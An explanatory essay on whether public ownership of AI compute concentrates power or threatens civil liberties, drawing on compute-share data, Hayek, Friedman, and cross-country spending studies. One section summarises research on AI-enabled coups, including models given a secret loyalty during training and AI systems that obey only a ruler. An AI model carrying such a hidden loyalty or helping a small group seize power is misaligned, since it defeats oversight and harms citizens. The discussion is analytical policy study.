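# Public ownership of AI compute and its effects on power concentration and civil liberties

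## What public ownership of AI compute means, and how much of it exists

Compute is the chips, data centres and power supply that developers use to train and run AI systems. Private companies own most of it. Governments own some, chiefly supercomputers built for science and weapons research, and in 2026 politicians in several countries proposed that the state own more. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that US President Trump showed an interest in public shareholdings in the leading AI companies, and that a draft Senate bill mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

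Supporters of public ownership expect it to widen access to AI compute, which a handful of firms now hold, while critics expect a state that owns the machines to eventually use them against its own citizens. No study has tested directly whether public ownership of compute concentrates power or harms civil liberties. The evidence comes from general arguments about state ownership and from other industries and periods, and how well it applies to AI compute depends a good deal on what "ownership" means.

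### Why training needs a very large facility

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, using a large body of data. Many chips share this work and continually exchange intermediate results, so developers place them close together and connect them with fast links.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate how fast a computer a training run needs by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the length of the run in seconds, then allowing for chips that reach only about 40 per cent of their advertised speed. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations that has to finish in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) needs a computer with an advertised speed of 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4), or roughly 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has an advertised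 speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the run needs some 145,000 of them. With a thousand chips, it would take about forty years.

A frontier training cluster is a facility large enough to train the most capable models of its time, so the threshold moves every few months. In March 2025 the largest known cluster was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion, and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest, at about 1,037 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego draws on average. The definition is slightly imprecise because developers can spread one training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

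### Six arrangements

Public ownership means that a state body holds legal title to a computing facility, or a majority of the company that owns it. Public control means that a state body can decide what the facility is used for, whoever owns it. Writers on the subject often conflate the two. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) defines public ownership as direct government ownership *and* control. It uses a wider term, "public compute", for any scheme that spends government money on access to computing. That includes vouchers that Indian start-ups can spend with commercial providers, although the state owns none of the facilities. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "public AI" for systems with transparent governance, open access to their components and a defined public function. On its six-level scale of "publicness", a government-funded supercomputer reaches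 only the third level.

It is more useful, for present purposes, to ask who holds which right over the machine. Six arrangements cover most of the ground.

A state can run a facility with its own staff, as the US National Energy Technology Laboratory does with its Joule supercomputer. It can also own the machine and hire an operator. The US Department of Energy owns Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and UT-Battelle, a partnership between a university and a research institute, operates it under contract. Governments can also pool their money in a shared research facility, such as the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which dates from 2018 and provides supercomputers to researchers across national borders.

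A state can also own or control compute indirectly, through a company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, owns the AI company Humain. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, Humain's planned site is to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips and grow to as much as 500 megawatts. A government may instead take a minority equity stake in a company, as the US did in Intel, although Intel makes chips and is not a large supplier of compute. Finally, a company may keep full ownership but act under state orders. In 2023, a US executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers to report their safety tests and their large compute clusters.

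| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who allocates time | Who can see the workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility run by the state | A state body | The same body | Its own staff |
| State-owned, contractor-operated | A state body | The state body, often with expert panels | The contractor's staff; the state body under the contract |
| Shared research facility | A joint public body, sometimes with the host | The funders, by agreed shares, with expert panels | The host centre's staff |
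| Company owned by a sovereign fund | The company | Managers whom the fund can replace | The company's staff; the state as far as law or the board allows |
| Minority equity stake | The company | The company's managers | The company's staff; the state only through other powers |
| Private ownership under state orders | The company | The company, within the order | The company's staff; the state as far as the order requires |

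The table shows typical cases, and a contract or statute can change any entry. Still, it suggests that legal ownership is a poor guide to the other entries. A government that orders a private cluster's owner to report on its use may know more about what runs there than a government that holds shares in the owner. The Cairo Review describes formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum of state control, most of which involves no change of owner.

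OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of the compute they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A state that bought a majority of OpenAI would therefore acquire a developer and its leases, but few of the machines.

The table also leaves out the people who use the facility. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes state and market arrangements from a commons, where most people affected by the rules can help change them. It cites EuroHPC as an example of pooled public compute. But pooling does not by itself give researchers a say in the rules, and a shared facility may be more like an ordinary state laboratory than the word "commons" implies.

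### How much compute states own

Pilz and colleagues still provide the best count by sector, with data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included a system if it used AI chips and, when it began operating, had at least 1 per cent of the leading machine's performance. Companies' share of total computing performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. Systems with mixed ownership made up the remainder.

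The public share of computing power fell because private clusters grew faster, not because governments sold their machines. Epoch AI finds from the same data that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, which compounds to more than thirtyfold over six years, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year. Among the largest systems, the gap reflects spending. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Colossus. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance.

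These shares are uncertain because the dataset captures only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is also uneven, with about 43 per cent of Meta's chips included and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues warn that a single additional system can noticeably alter the distribution. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the gaps probably make the public share look too large. The direction of the change seems reliable, but the figure of 15 per cent is best read as a rough ceiling.

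A second difficulty is that the dataset's categories do not match state ownership exactly. It counts a university's machine as public even if no state owns the university, and a company's machine as private. A state-owned company does not clearly fit either category. The mixed category covers joint ownership and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government, and Epoch AI puts Humain's planned site there. The 15 per cent therefore includes some compute that no state owns and may omit some that a state owns through a company.

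Newer figures group owners by company rather than by sector. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are private companies, so states can have owned at most the other 29 per cent of the compute the estimate covers, and in practice a good deal less. That remainder also includes xAI, smaller cloud firms, Chinese buyers and a sizeable group of unidentified customers. Epoch AI cautions that its Chinese category does not mean ownership by the Chinese government, and that it attributes ownership informally rather than by strict legal criteria. These figures do not give a public share for 2026, but they make a large recovery in that share since early 2025 look unlikely.

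### Power concentration and civil liberties

Power concentration is a fall in the number of independent actors who must consent to decisions that bind others. For example, if an interior ministry wants to search a population's private messages with a large model, the owner of any machines it rents can refuse. The ministry can avoid that refusal by owning the machines, though a court or legislature might still block the search. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly similar, because the company would not accept the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but it refused as the models' developer rather than as the data centre's owner.

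Civil liberties are freedom of expression, association, movement and religion, as well as privacy and protection from arbitrary arrest and search. Power concentration and the loss of civil liberties can occur separately. A government may concentrate power for years before it makes arbitrary arrests, and a state with many independent centres of power can still treat a minority badly.

Most comparisons between countries take their measures from one of two organisations. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to answer detailed questions year by year. A statistical model then combines the answers and corrects for experts who grade more harshly than others. V-Dem's civil liberties index runs from 0 to 1 and is based on questions about political violence by the state, political liberties such as free expression,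 and private liberties such as religion and movement. V-Dem separately asks whether the state owns or directly controls important sectors of the economy. The five possible answers range from 0, where the state owns or directly controls virtually all valuable capital, to 4, where it owns or controls very little, so a high score means little state ownership.

Freedom House, an American non-profit, has analysts and outside advisers score each country on 25 questions worth up to four points each, for a maximum of 100. Ten questions concern political rights. The other fifteen concern civil liberties, covering expression and belief, association, the rule of law and personal autonomy.

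These measures have some problems when applied to compute. V-Dem's item on state ownership covers ownership *or* direct control, so it merges two things that the table above separates. Both organisations also count the right to own property among the liberties they score, so a country that forbids private business loses points for freedom partly by definition. And because V-Dem asks about ownership and civil liberties in the same questionnaire, an expert with a low opinion of a government may mark it down on both.

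Neither organisation counts how many actors must consent to a decision. V-Dem's indices of legislative and judicial constraints on the executive come closest, but they cover restraints within the state, so they would not capture the loss of a private owner who could have refused.

### Three claims

The assertion that public ownership of compute endangers freedom contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

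The weakest claim is that countries or industries with more state ownership tend to have fewer liberties. Scores of the kind just described can test this, as long as the measure of freedom excludes property rights.

A stronger claim is that state ownership causes the loss of freedom. The two could also be correlated because rulers who already intend to silence opponents seize the firms that might finance them. Or a third factor, called a confounder, could cause both. For example, a revolution may bring in nationalisation and censorship in the same year. To support the causal claim, a study has to show at least that ownership changed first and that freedom then fell further than in similar places where ownership didn't change.

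The last claim, that the finding carries over to compute, would be open to doubt even if the studies of other industries were perfect. National scores describe whole economies and are too coarse to reflect one data centre. A cluster is also easier to repurpose than most state property. The same machine can model the climate one week and sift private messages the next, so control over its workloads matters more. However, a cluster quickly falls behind newer ones. The US government owned Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, but by March 2025 Colossus had more than fifty times its performance, according to Pilz and colleagues. A state therefore has to keep buying new machines to maintain whatever power it gains from owning a frontier cluster.

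## Theoretical arguments that state ownership threatens or protects freedom

The claim that state ownership reduces freedom needs an explanation of how owning machines gives a government more power over its citizens. Economists and political theorists have proposed several, as well as explanations of how state ownership could protect freedom. The oldest concern whole economies, and it isn't obvious that they apply when the state owns only data centres.

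### Hayek on control of the means

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, argued against central planning, under which one authority directs production throughout the economy. Supporters of planning assured people that it would restrict them only in economic matters. Hayek replied that nobody has purely economic ends, because people want money and goods for the sake of something else. His argument runs roughly as follows:

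1. People depend on what others produce for almost everything they do, including how they spend their leisure.
2. Under central planning, one authority controls that production.
3. There is never enough for every purpose, so the authority has to decide which purposes come first.
4. A person whose purpose ranks low cannot turn to another supplier.
5. The authority therefore decides, in effect, which purposes people can pursue.

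Officials could control which purposes people can pursue by deciding what gets produced, even without rationing consumer goods. Because resources are scarce, they would have to rank those purposes, whatever their motives or their opinion of the people involved.

Hayek thought that nationalisation creates a power nobody had before, rather than only moving power from rich owners to officials. In his view, as long as many owners act independently, none of them can settle a particular person's fate, because that person can try another. For example, he thought that a member of a small religious minority who owns nothing is freer if fellow members have property and can employ him than if he holds a nominal share in common property.

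Hayek also thought that a planner could discriminate without passing an openly discriminatory law. He reports that Central European governments oppressed national minorities through economic measures against the industries in which those minorities were concentrated, without breaking the letter of the laws that protected them. An agency that allocates computing time could do something similar. For example, it could deprive investigative journalists of compute, without naming them, by giving low priority to projects that analyse government records.

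The argument depends mainly on its second step, which fits compute badly. A government that owned every cluster in the country would still leave food, housing and most jobs in other hands. Hayek says that once intervention goes "beyond a certain degree", planners will have to keep extending it, but no one could apply that threshold to a data centre. For compute, the conclusion therefore depends on how many activities need it and whether a user whom the state refuses can go elsewhere. While private firms own most AI compute, as they do now, such a user can rent from one of them. If the state owned every frontier training cluster in the country, a developer would have to go abroad. Hayek described state control of foreign exchange as a decisive step towards totalitarianism, because it let officials stop people from travelling and from buying foreign books. A ban on renting foreign compute would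 similarly stop developers from turning to suppliers abroad.

Where a monopoly is inevitable, Hayek thought that strict state control of a private monopolist would probably work better than state management, even if the service got worse. A government that runs a monopoly has a reason to protect it, and anyone who criticises the monopoly is then criticising the government. So if frontier compute tends towards monopoly, Hayek's case against nationalising it is also a case for regulating its owners strictly.

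### Friedman's dissenter

In *The Road to Serfdom* (Teaching American History's online edition), the economist Friedrich Hayek concedes that private economic power can coerce people, but says that it never controls a person's whole life. Milton Friedman, another economist, later centred a narrower argument on the danger Hayek saw in a state that is the only employer.

Friedman (1962) argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* that competitive capitalism protects political freedom by keeping economic and political power in separate hands, so that one can offset the other. He thought political power has something like a fixed total, so a central government usually gains it at the expense of local ones, whereas a country can add a millionaire without losing another. He expected power to become concentrated almost inevitably if the state absorbed economic power as well. He considered private enterprise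 necessary for political freedom but clearly not sufficient, since Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia had private enterprise without political freedom.

Friedman's article *Capitalism and Freedom* (1981), which Liberty Fund reprinted from the *New Individualist Review*, shows the mechanism most clearly. He imagines a socialist society whose leaders and public sincerely want to let people campaign for capitalism, and asks how they could make that possible.

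The campaigner first needs a living, and because everyone works for the state, the government would have to promise not to dismiss employees who want to abolish the system. Friedman regards this as the easiest hurdle, although the American loyalty investigations of the McCarthy period showed how hard governments find it. Next, the campaigner needs money. The rich would mostly be senior officials and their favourites, who are unlikely to fund subversion. The public would make small donations only after being persuaded, which costs money. A state fund for dissent would attract more applicants than it could pay, so officials would have to choose among them. Finally, the campaigner has to persuade government enterprises to sell paper, print and deliver the material, and rent out a hall.

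In a capitalist society, by contrast, the campaigner has to convince only a few of many possible backers. Friedrich Engels, a businessman, financed Karl Marx. A publisher may print a book he disagrees with if he expects it to sell. Essential Scholars (2022), a restatement of the argument for general readers, adds recording studios and internet providers to the list of things a dissenter needs. It also says the problem arises if the government "heavily regulates their owners", which implies that the problem depends on control and perhaps not on legal title.

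For compute, this argument is harder to dismiss than Hayek's because it does not assume bad rulers and applies even if the state owns only the things that dissent requires. A campaigner rarely needs a frontier training cluster, but she may well need the models trained on one to research, translate or write. If one state body trained all of those models, she would depend on it for them, like the man who has to get his paper from a government mill.

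Friedman's main example, however, weakens the contrast with private ownership. From 1947 the American film industry blacklisted about 150 people as suspected communists. One of them, Dalton Trumbo, wrote an Oscar-winning script under a false name, and by 1959 blacklisted writers had reportedly worked on at least 15 per cent of current Hollywood films. Friedman argued that studios cheated on the blacklist because it cost them money, and he doubted that a state film company would have done the same. But these private studios publicly kept up the blacklist for more than a decade after a congressional hearing made the writers controversial. Private owners gave in to political pressure, and competition softened the consequences only because many studios could hire in secret.

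Compute offers less of that protection. A leading cluster costs billions of dollars, so few firms can enter the market, and five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. The paper seller in Friedman's story also doesn't know whether his paper will carry the *Wall Street Journal* or the communist *Worker*, whereas a cloud company that rents out thousands of chips for months knows its customer and can refuse people whose aims it dislikes or whom the government dislikes.

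In a Fraser Institute discussion of his chapter, Friedman later conceded that economic, political and civil freedom were less closely linked than he and his wife Rose had believed. His example was Hong Kong, which he thought would have less economic and civil freedom if it had elections. The economist Gordon Tullock preferred the example of Sweden, where nearly two-thirds of national income passed through the government and nobody seemed less free to speak. The Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck then pointed out that his government owned only about 7 per cent of manufacturing. Sweden is therefore a weak test of an argument about ownership, because its government taxed and transferred a great deal but owned little.

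Lindbeck went further and could imagine a free country in which the state owned nearly everything, as long as private people, organisations and parties owned the mass media. When asked where they would get their paper, he said, "That is an open question." A state monopoly on compute would raise the same difficulty, since privately owned media would depend on the state for the machines they use.

At the same meeting, the economist Michael Parkin suggested that competition, meaning free entry and exit, matters more than whether owners are private or public. I think this is the better reading of Friedman's mechanism.

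 Every step in it turns on whether the dissenter has somebody else to ask.

### Political favours and pressure on speech

In 2026 an essay from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, applied this tradition to AI. It covers both full nationalisation and government equity stakes, and adds a step that Friedman left out. Once officials help decide which AI firms get support, the firms have a reason to court them, and politicians gain donors and allies who depend on their goodwill. In Friedman's terms, an industry that might have funded the opposition then has a reason not to. R Street cites OECD reports that found state-owned enterprises suffer from political interference and can become channels for party finance and patronage.

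The essay also warns that state shareholders would press companies over what their models may say. Its evidence that ownership would cause this pressure is mixed. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, which shows that even a small holding can give the government real influence. But the essay's main speech example is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Those broadcasters are private companies, and the threat relied on regulatory power.

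R Street recommends broad taxes and generally applicable rules instead of state ownership. It also quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect the companies it regulates. This is a problem for Hayek's preferred remedy, strict control of private monopolies, because the regulators may come to side with the monopolist.

### Rulers who need fewer people

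Friedman's dissenter depends on the state for a job, but rulers have also depended on other people, because a government can do little if soldiers, police and officials refuse to carry out its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove rulers' dependence on others, and describes three ways a small group might use it to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which would persist when other institutions adopted the model. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better than any others at cyberattack, weapons design or strategy.

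Ownership of compute affects three ways of concentrating power differently. A ruler who replaces a ministry's staff with AI needs computers to run it on, and a private host could switch them off. Government ownership of the computers removes that risk for the ruler. Whoever owns the only cluster that can train the best systems can also more easily get sole access to them. Building a secret loyalty into an AI system, however, requires access to the training process, which an engineer at a contractor might have even when the minister who nominally owns the facility does not.

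Company executives could take the same routes, so this is an argument against letting any small group direct the most capable systems unobserved. State ownership makes a coup harder for a chief executive and easier for a head of government. The second effect seems more worrying, because a head of government already commands the army and can present the early steps as lawful.

The argument rests on a forecast that AI will do the work of soldiers and officials well enough for a would-be ruler to do without people who refuse orders. Even if that happens, the ruler will still fail if several independent bodies must approve what the systems do, or if the systems refuse unlawful orders, and neither condition depends on who owns the hardware.

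### One project in place of several

A related worry is that merging AI projects would concentrate power. Largely for this reason, Rose Hadshar's essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, opposes combining the efforts of the United States and its allies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The essay acknowledges that a merger might end the race among Western companies and make their models easier to guard against theft.

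When several projects compete, each has customers who can leave and rivals who can test its claims. If one builds a system that favours its owners, the others can use their own comparable systems to detect or resist it. A single project has no such rivals at home, and the officials who run it may understand its capabilities better than the legislators and judges who are supposed to supervise them. R Street quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, as saying that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort the production of knowledge as well as censor it.

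Yet a merger and a change of ownership can happen separately. A government could buy two developers and leave them under separate management, or private firms could merge with no government involved. Friedman's principles leave some room for the first possibility. He wanted government power dispersed as well as limited, and preferred the county to the state and the state to Washington, since people can move away from a local authority whose policies they dislike. By that reasoning, ten clusters owned by ten regional governments would be less dangerous than one national cluster of the same total size. However, each regional government would need its own budget and managers, because a national ministry that paid for all ten clusters could probably direct them as one.

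### Public ownership as a check on private owners

Advocates of public AI point to the industry's existing concentration. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, reports scholars' warnings that a few firms dominate several layers of the industry, from chips to models, and could abuse their position. Some advocates, including Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), therefore call for governments to develop AI themselves.

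One argument for public ownership is that people can vote out a government but not the private owners of large clusters, who decide who may use them and on what terms. A private organisation that nobody can replace may also discourage free speech more than an elected government does. In the Fraser Institute discussion, Lindbeck said that Swedes hesitated more to criticise their trade unions than their government, because unions could affect a person's promotion and the same leaders stayed in charge for decades.

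Elections are only a crude check on how a government runs its data centres, though, because voters choose a government on taxes, health care and much else, and few of them will know how an agency allocates computing time. The check also works only if an opposition can organise, publish and raise money, which Friedman thought state ownership would endanger. The accountability argument is therefore strongest in countries whose liberties are already secure. Friedman also argued that control of a power may later pass to different people.

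The other part of the case is about competition and does not require voters to pay attention. Sitaraman and Parek use "public AI" to mean government efforts to develop any layer of the technology, and they distinguish four approaches. Only one, the public option, clearly adds a competitor, because the government creates and runs its own service while private ones continue. Users whom the private firms refuse or overcharge can then go to the public provider, so the firms lose some of their power to dictate terms. The government gains some independence too. Sitaraman and Parek warn that a state that buys all its AI from a few companies comes to depend on them, citing an earlier Vanderbilt paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI* by Sitaraman and Pascal (2024).

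The other approaches can work against this aim. Under "outsourced provision", governments buy or accept AI resources from private firms, which may entrench the largest firms. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, for example, relied mainly on donations from companies such as Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under "networked collaboration", governments pay universities and research institutes to run shared facilities and leave many technical decisions to them. Under "state-corporate fusion", the state acts through investment funds and companies it owns, so leaders can control AI development directly. This comes close to what Hayek feared, although it counts as public AI like the other three approaches. Sitaraman and Parek place China in this category.

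A public option may also be too small to matter. Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that even research networks need massive scale and long-term funding to compete with private firms for staff and resources. The largest public machines have fallen far behind the leading private clusters. A facility that serves only scientists also gives start-ups and newspapers no alternative to the private firms.

R Street's objections mostly don't apply to a public option, in which the government runs its own AI service alongside private ones. The essay argues against government ownership and co-ownership of AI companies, and praises an industry with many models and competing perspectives. A public provider would add to that variety. But the essay's account of regulatory capture suggests that a government running its own service has a reason to write rules that favour it, which could turn the service into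 a protected monopoly.

### The narrow corridor

The two camps disagree partly because one fears a state that nothing restrains, and the other fears private power that the state is too weak to control. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) addresses both fears using an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce laws and society is strong enough to restrain the state. In the paper's account, AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state far better surveillance and enforcement tools or by giving private actors capabilities that the state cannot keep up with.

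Friedman would have accepted the general point, since he called government both necessary to preserve freedom and a threat to it. The corridor argument also implies that the same policy can have opposite effects in different places. A public cluster might help a government that cannot check what AI companies tell it, but harm citizens where the courts already defer to the president. The economic historian Douglass North argued similarly in the Fraser Institute discussion that a rule that would destroy freedom in one society may not do so in another, because norms of behaviour differ as well as laws.

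This flexibility is also the theory's main weakness. Any outcome fits it unless somebody measures the strength of state and society before the policy begins, and nobody can say in advance where the edges of the corridor lie. A single scale from weak to strong also cannot describe every state. Hayek thought that a state entangled in running monopolies would have "crushing power over the individual" but be weak at making policy, because it would come to serve the people who run the monopolies. A government could therefore become more dangerous to its citizens and less able to restrain powerful interests at the same time.

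### What a concentration index leaves out

An invented example shows that the effect of state ownership on concentration depends heavily on whether the state takes over existing machines or builds new ones. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers, is the sum of the squares of all owners' percentage shares of a market. It ranges from near zero, when there are very many small owners, to 10,000, when there is only one.

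If five firms own all the compute in a country, with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares) is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

| Case | Shares of compute (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Five private firms | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
| The state takes over the two largest and directs them jointly | 55, 20, 15, 10 | 3,750 |
| The state builds a new facility with 20% of the enlarged total | 24, 20, 20, 16, 12, 8 | 1,840 |

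The takeover raises the index by 1,500, which is twice the product of the two shares the state combines (2 × 30 × 25). If the state bought the same two firms and left them truly independent of each other, the index would stay at 2,250. The new facility lowers the index because each private firm's share shrinks by a fifth and no firms merge.

By this measure, making a public facility larger reduces concentration only up to a point. If the old index is H and the new facility has a fraction s of the enlarged total, the new index is (1 − s)²H + 10,000s². With H at 2,250, the index is lowest, at about 1,837, when the state's share is about 18 per cent. Above about 37 per cent, the index is higher than it was before the state built anything, and at 50 per cent it is about 3,060.

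These numbers measure shares of compute and do not distinguish between kinds of owner. They leave out a minority stake that the state holds in all five firms, and the difference between a cluster that can train a frontier model and a collection of small ones that cannot. Most seriously, they leave out the state's command of the police and the courts. A firm with 20 per cent of the compute can refuse a customer or raise its prices, but a state with the same share can also tax and license the other owners, search their premises and prosecute their customers. Hayek similarly argued that a millionaire neighbour has much less power over him than the lowest official who wields the state's coercive power.

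The index can fall while power becomes more concentrated. If five firms own all the compute, an interior ministry that wants to search private messages needs at least one of them to host the work. Once the state has its own facility, the index drops from 2,250 to 1,840, but the ministry no longer needs any of the firms.

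## Comparisons of countries by size of public spending

Many researchers have tested Hayek's and Friedman's predictions about whole economies using public spending as a share of national output (GDP), which is easy to find. That share includes the wages of soldiers and teachers, but also transfers such as pensions, which are money the state collects from some people and pays to others to spend as they like. It therefore measures how much money passes through the government and is a poor guide to what the government owns.

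### Hayek's slippery slope

Hayek predicted that a mixed economy, in which markets coexist with a large state, would tend to slide into totalitarianism. Alves and Meadowcroft (2014), in *Hayek's Slippery Slope, the Stability of the Mixed Economy*, reconstruct his argument, which begins with a government guaranteeing one occupation a certain income or setting an output target for some product. Protecting that group makes everyone else less secure, so others demand protection too. Each measure causes problems that seem to call for another, until a frustrated public wants an "economic dictator" who can get things done. This can happen even if nobody wants a dictatorship at the outset. Hayek thought people could still turn back if they saw where they were heading, and he accepted a limited welfare state.

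Hayek gave only one hint of where the danger becomes acute. He thought that a state directly controlling the use of more than half of national income would indirectly control almost all of economic life. By an official estimate, German public authorities directly controlled the use of 53 per cent in 1928.

Alves and Meadowcroft compare this threshold with the later history of ten Western countries. The table gives public spending as a percentage of GDP for seven of them, and the average for all ten.

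| Country | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 25.0 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| Italy | 30.1 | 31.1 | 30.1 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| Netherlands | 13.5 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| Spain | 9.3 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 32.2 | 45.1 |
| Sweden | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 54.5 |
| United Kingdom | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 | 51.0 |
| United States | 12.1 | 19.4 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 42.2 |
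| Average of ten | 18.6 | 24.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 49.5 |

By 2010, the governments of six of the ten countries spent more than half of GDP. Yet for 2011 Freedom House gave all ten its best rating, 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, for both political rights and civil liberties. The 1937 figures also count against the threshold, because Germany under Nazi rule spent a smaller share of GDP than any of the ten democracies did in 2010. The early figures come from mixed sources and are reliable only for broad trends, but the gap is wide.

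Alves and Meadowcroft also look at thirteen countries with an authoritarian past or present, most of them formerly communist. Freedom House rated ten of these free in 2011, Ukraine partly free, and Russia and China not free. None had adopted anything close to laissez-faire. Alves and Meadowcroft conclude that the mixed economy is the most stable of the three systems. They explain this by the returns to lobbying. The first subsidy costs each taxpayer almost nothing and benefits its recipients a great deal, so small governments grow. As more groups lobby, less remains to capture, and the growth slows well before the state controls everything.

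This is good evidence that high spending does not by itself bring totalitarianism within a few decades. It can't rule out smaller losses, because a country can lose some freedom and still get the top rating. The comparison has no statistical controls, and its main sample consists of rich countries that were all free in 2011. In addition, Hayek mainly objected to the planning of production and incomes, which a state does not need to do to pay pensions.

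Sweden is a better test because its government did intervene heavily. Bergh, in *Hayekian Welfare States*, describes how Swedish governments of the 1970s tried to smooth out the business cycle and subsidised industries that could not compete. By 1993 the budget deficit was 13 per cent of GDP. On Hayek's account, this failure should have produced demands for more control. Instead, Swedish politicians freed markets and trimmed the welfare state, while public spending stayed above half of GDP. A country with weaker institutions might have reacted differently, but Sweden shows that heavy intervention does not always lead to ever more state control.

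James (1987), in *How Much Government?*, argues for large cuts in government, but notes that public spending passed 60 per cent of GDP in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. Friedman had warned in 1976 that freedom was close to extinction at that level, but none of the three countries lost basic freedoms in any dramatic way. Greece, Spain and Portugal became democracies in the mid-1970s while their budgets were growing.

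Public employment would be a closer measure of what Friedman feared, since his dissenter depends on the state for a job. Geoffrey Brennan's foreword to James's monograph reports that the Australian government employed about one civilian worker in twenty around 1900 and one in four by 1980. Australia remained a liberal democracy throughout, but three-quarters of civilian workers still had other employers, so a dissenter could work outside the government.

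### Larger budgets and personal freedom

Comparisons that cover many more countries tend to find more freedom where public spending is higher. *Freedom, Prosperity, and Big Government* (Dolan, 2017) found a correlation of 0.39 between public spending and personal freedom across 143 countries, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The personal freedom scores came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which rates countries from 0 to 10 on the rule of law, security, movement, assembly, information and personal relationships.

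Rich countries both spend more and have more freedom, so Dolan then held GDP per head constant. An extra ten percentage points of GDP in public spending was still associated with a personal freedom score about a quarter of a point higher. The association is modest, but it is the opposite of what Friedman's warning would suggest.

Dolan's next test, published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, added a measure of the quality of government based on indicators of honest courts, due process, property rights and corruption. Larger governments tended to score better on it. Once he controlled for quality as well as GDP per head, spending no longer had a statistically significant relationship with freedom, while quality had a strong one. This test used a wider index of freedom that combined personal and economic freedom, without the legal components, to limit overlap with the quality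 measure.

Plausibly, competent states are good at both collecting taxes and restraining their police, so spending would correlate with freedom without causing it. But some of the quality indicators, such as protection from arbitrary arrest, are themselves civil liberties, so controlling for them removes part of what the comparison is supposed to explain. If larger budgets pay for better courts, controlling for quality also hides a real benefit of spending.

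Comparing only rich, long-standing democracies avoids some of these problems. Among these countries, Kenworthy's *Is big government bad for freedom, civil society, and happiness?* (2017) found a correlation of +0.40 between average public spending over 2000–2014 and Cato's personal freedom scores for 2012. The correlation between spending and people's satisfaction with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, as measured by the Gallup World Poll, was +0.22. The comparisons had no controls, and with only about twenty countries, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

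Kenworthy's choice to compare only long-standing democracies also partly determines the result, because it excludes any democracy that spent heavily and then collapsed. The results undermine the claim that a big welfare state must make its citizens less free, but they cannot show how often heavy spending precedes the end of a democracy.

### What governments spend the money on

Comparing total spending may be misleading, since a government can spend the same amount on hospitals or on secret police. *Budgetary policy and political liberty* (Habibi, 1994) compared the central government budgets of 67 countries and found that those with more political liberty devoted larger shares to health and social security, while those with less devoted a larger share to defence. Higher capital spending and current spending on goods and services were also associated with less liberty. Total spending as a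 share of GDP was related to liberty too, but not linearly, so the results don't support a simple rule that more spending brings more or less freedom.

Some of these findings are the same finding, because the shares of a budget add up to 100 per cent and a government that gives a larger share to its army must give a smaller share to something else. Habibi's regressions also compare countries at one point in time, so they cannot show whether a country became free because it built hospitals or built hospitals because its voters were free to demand them.

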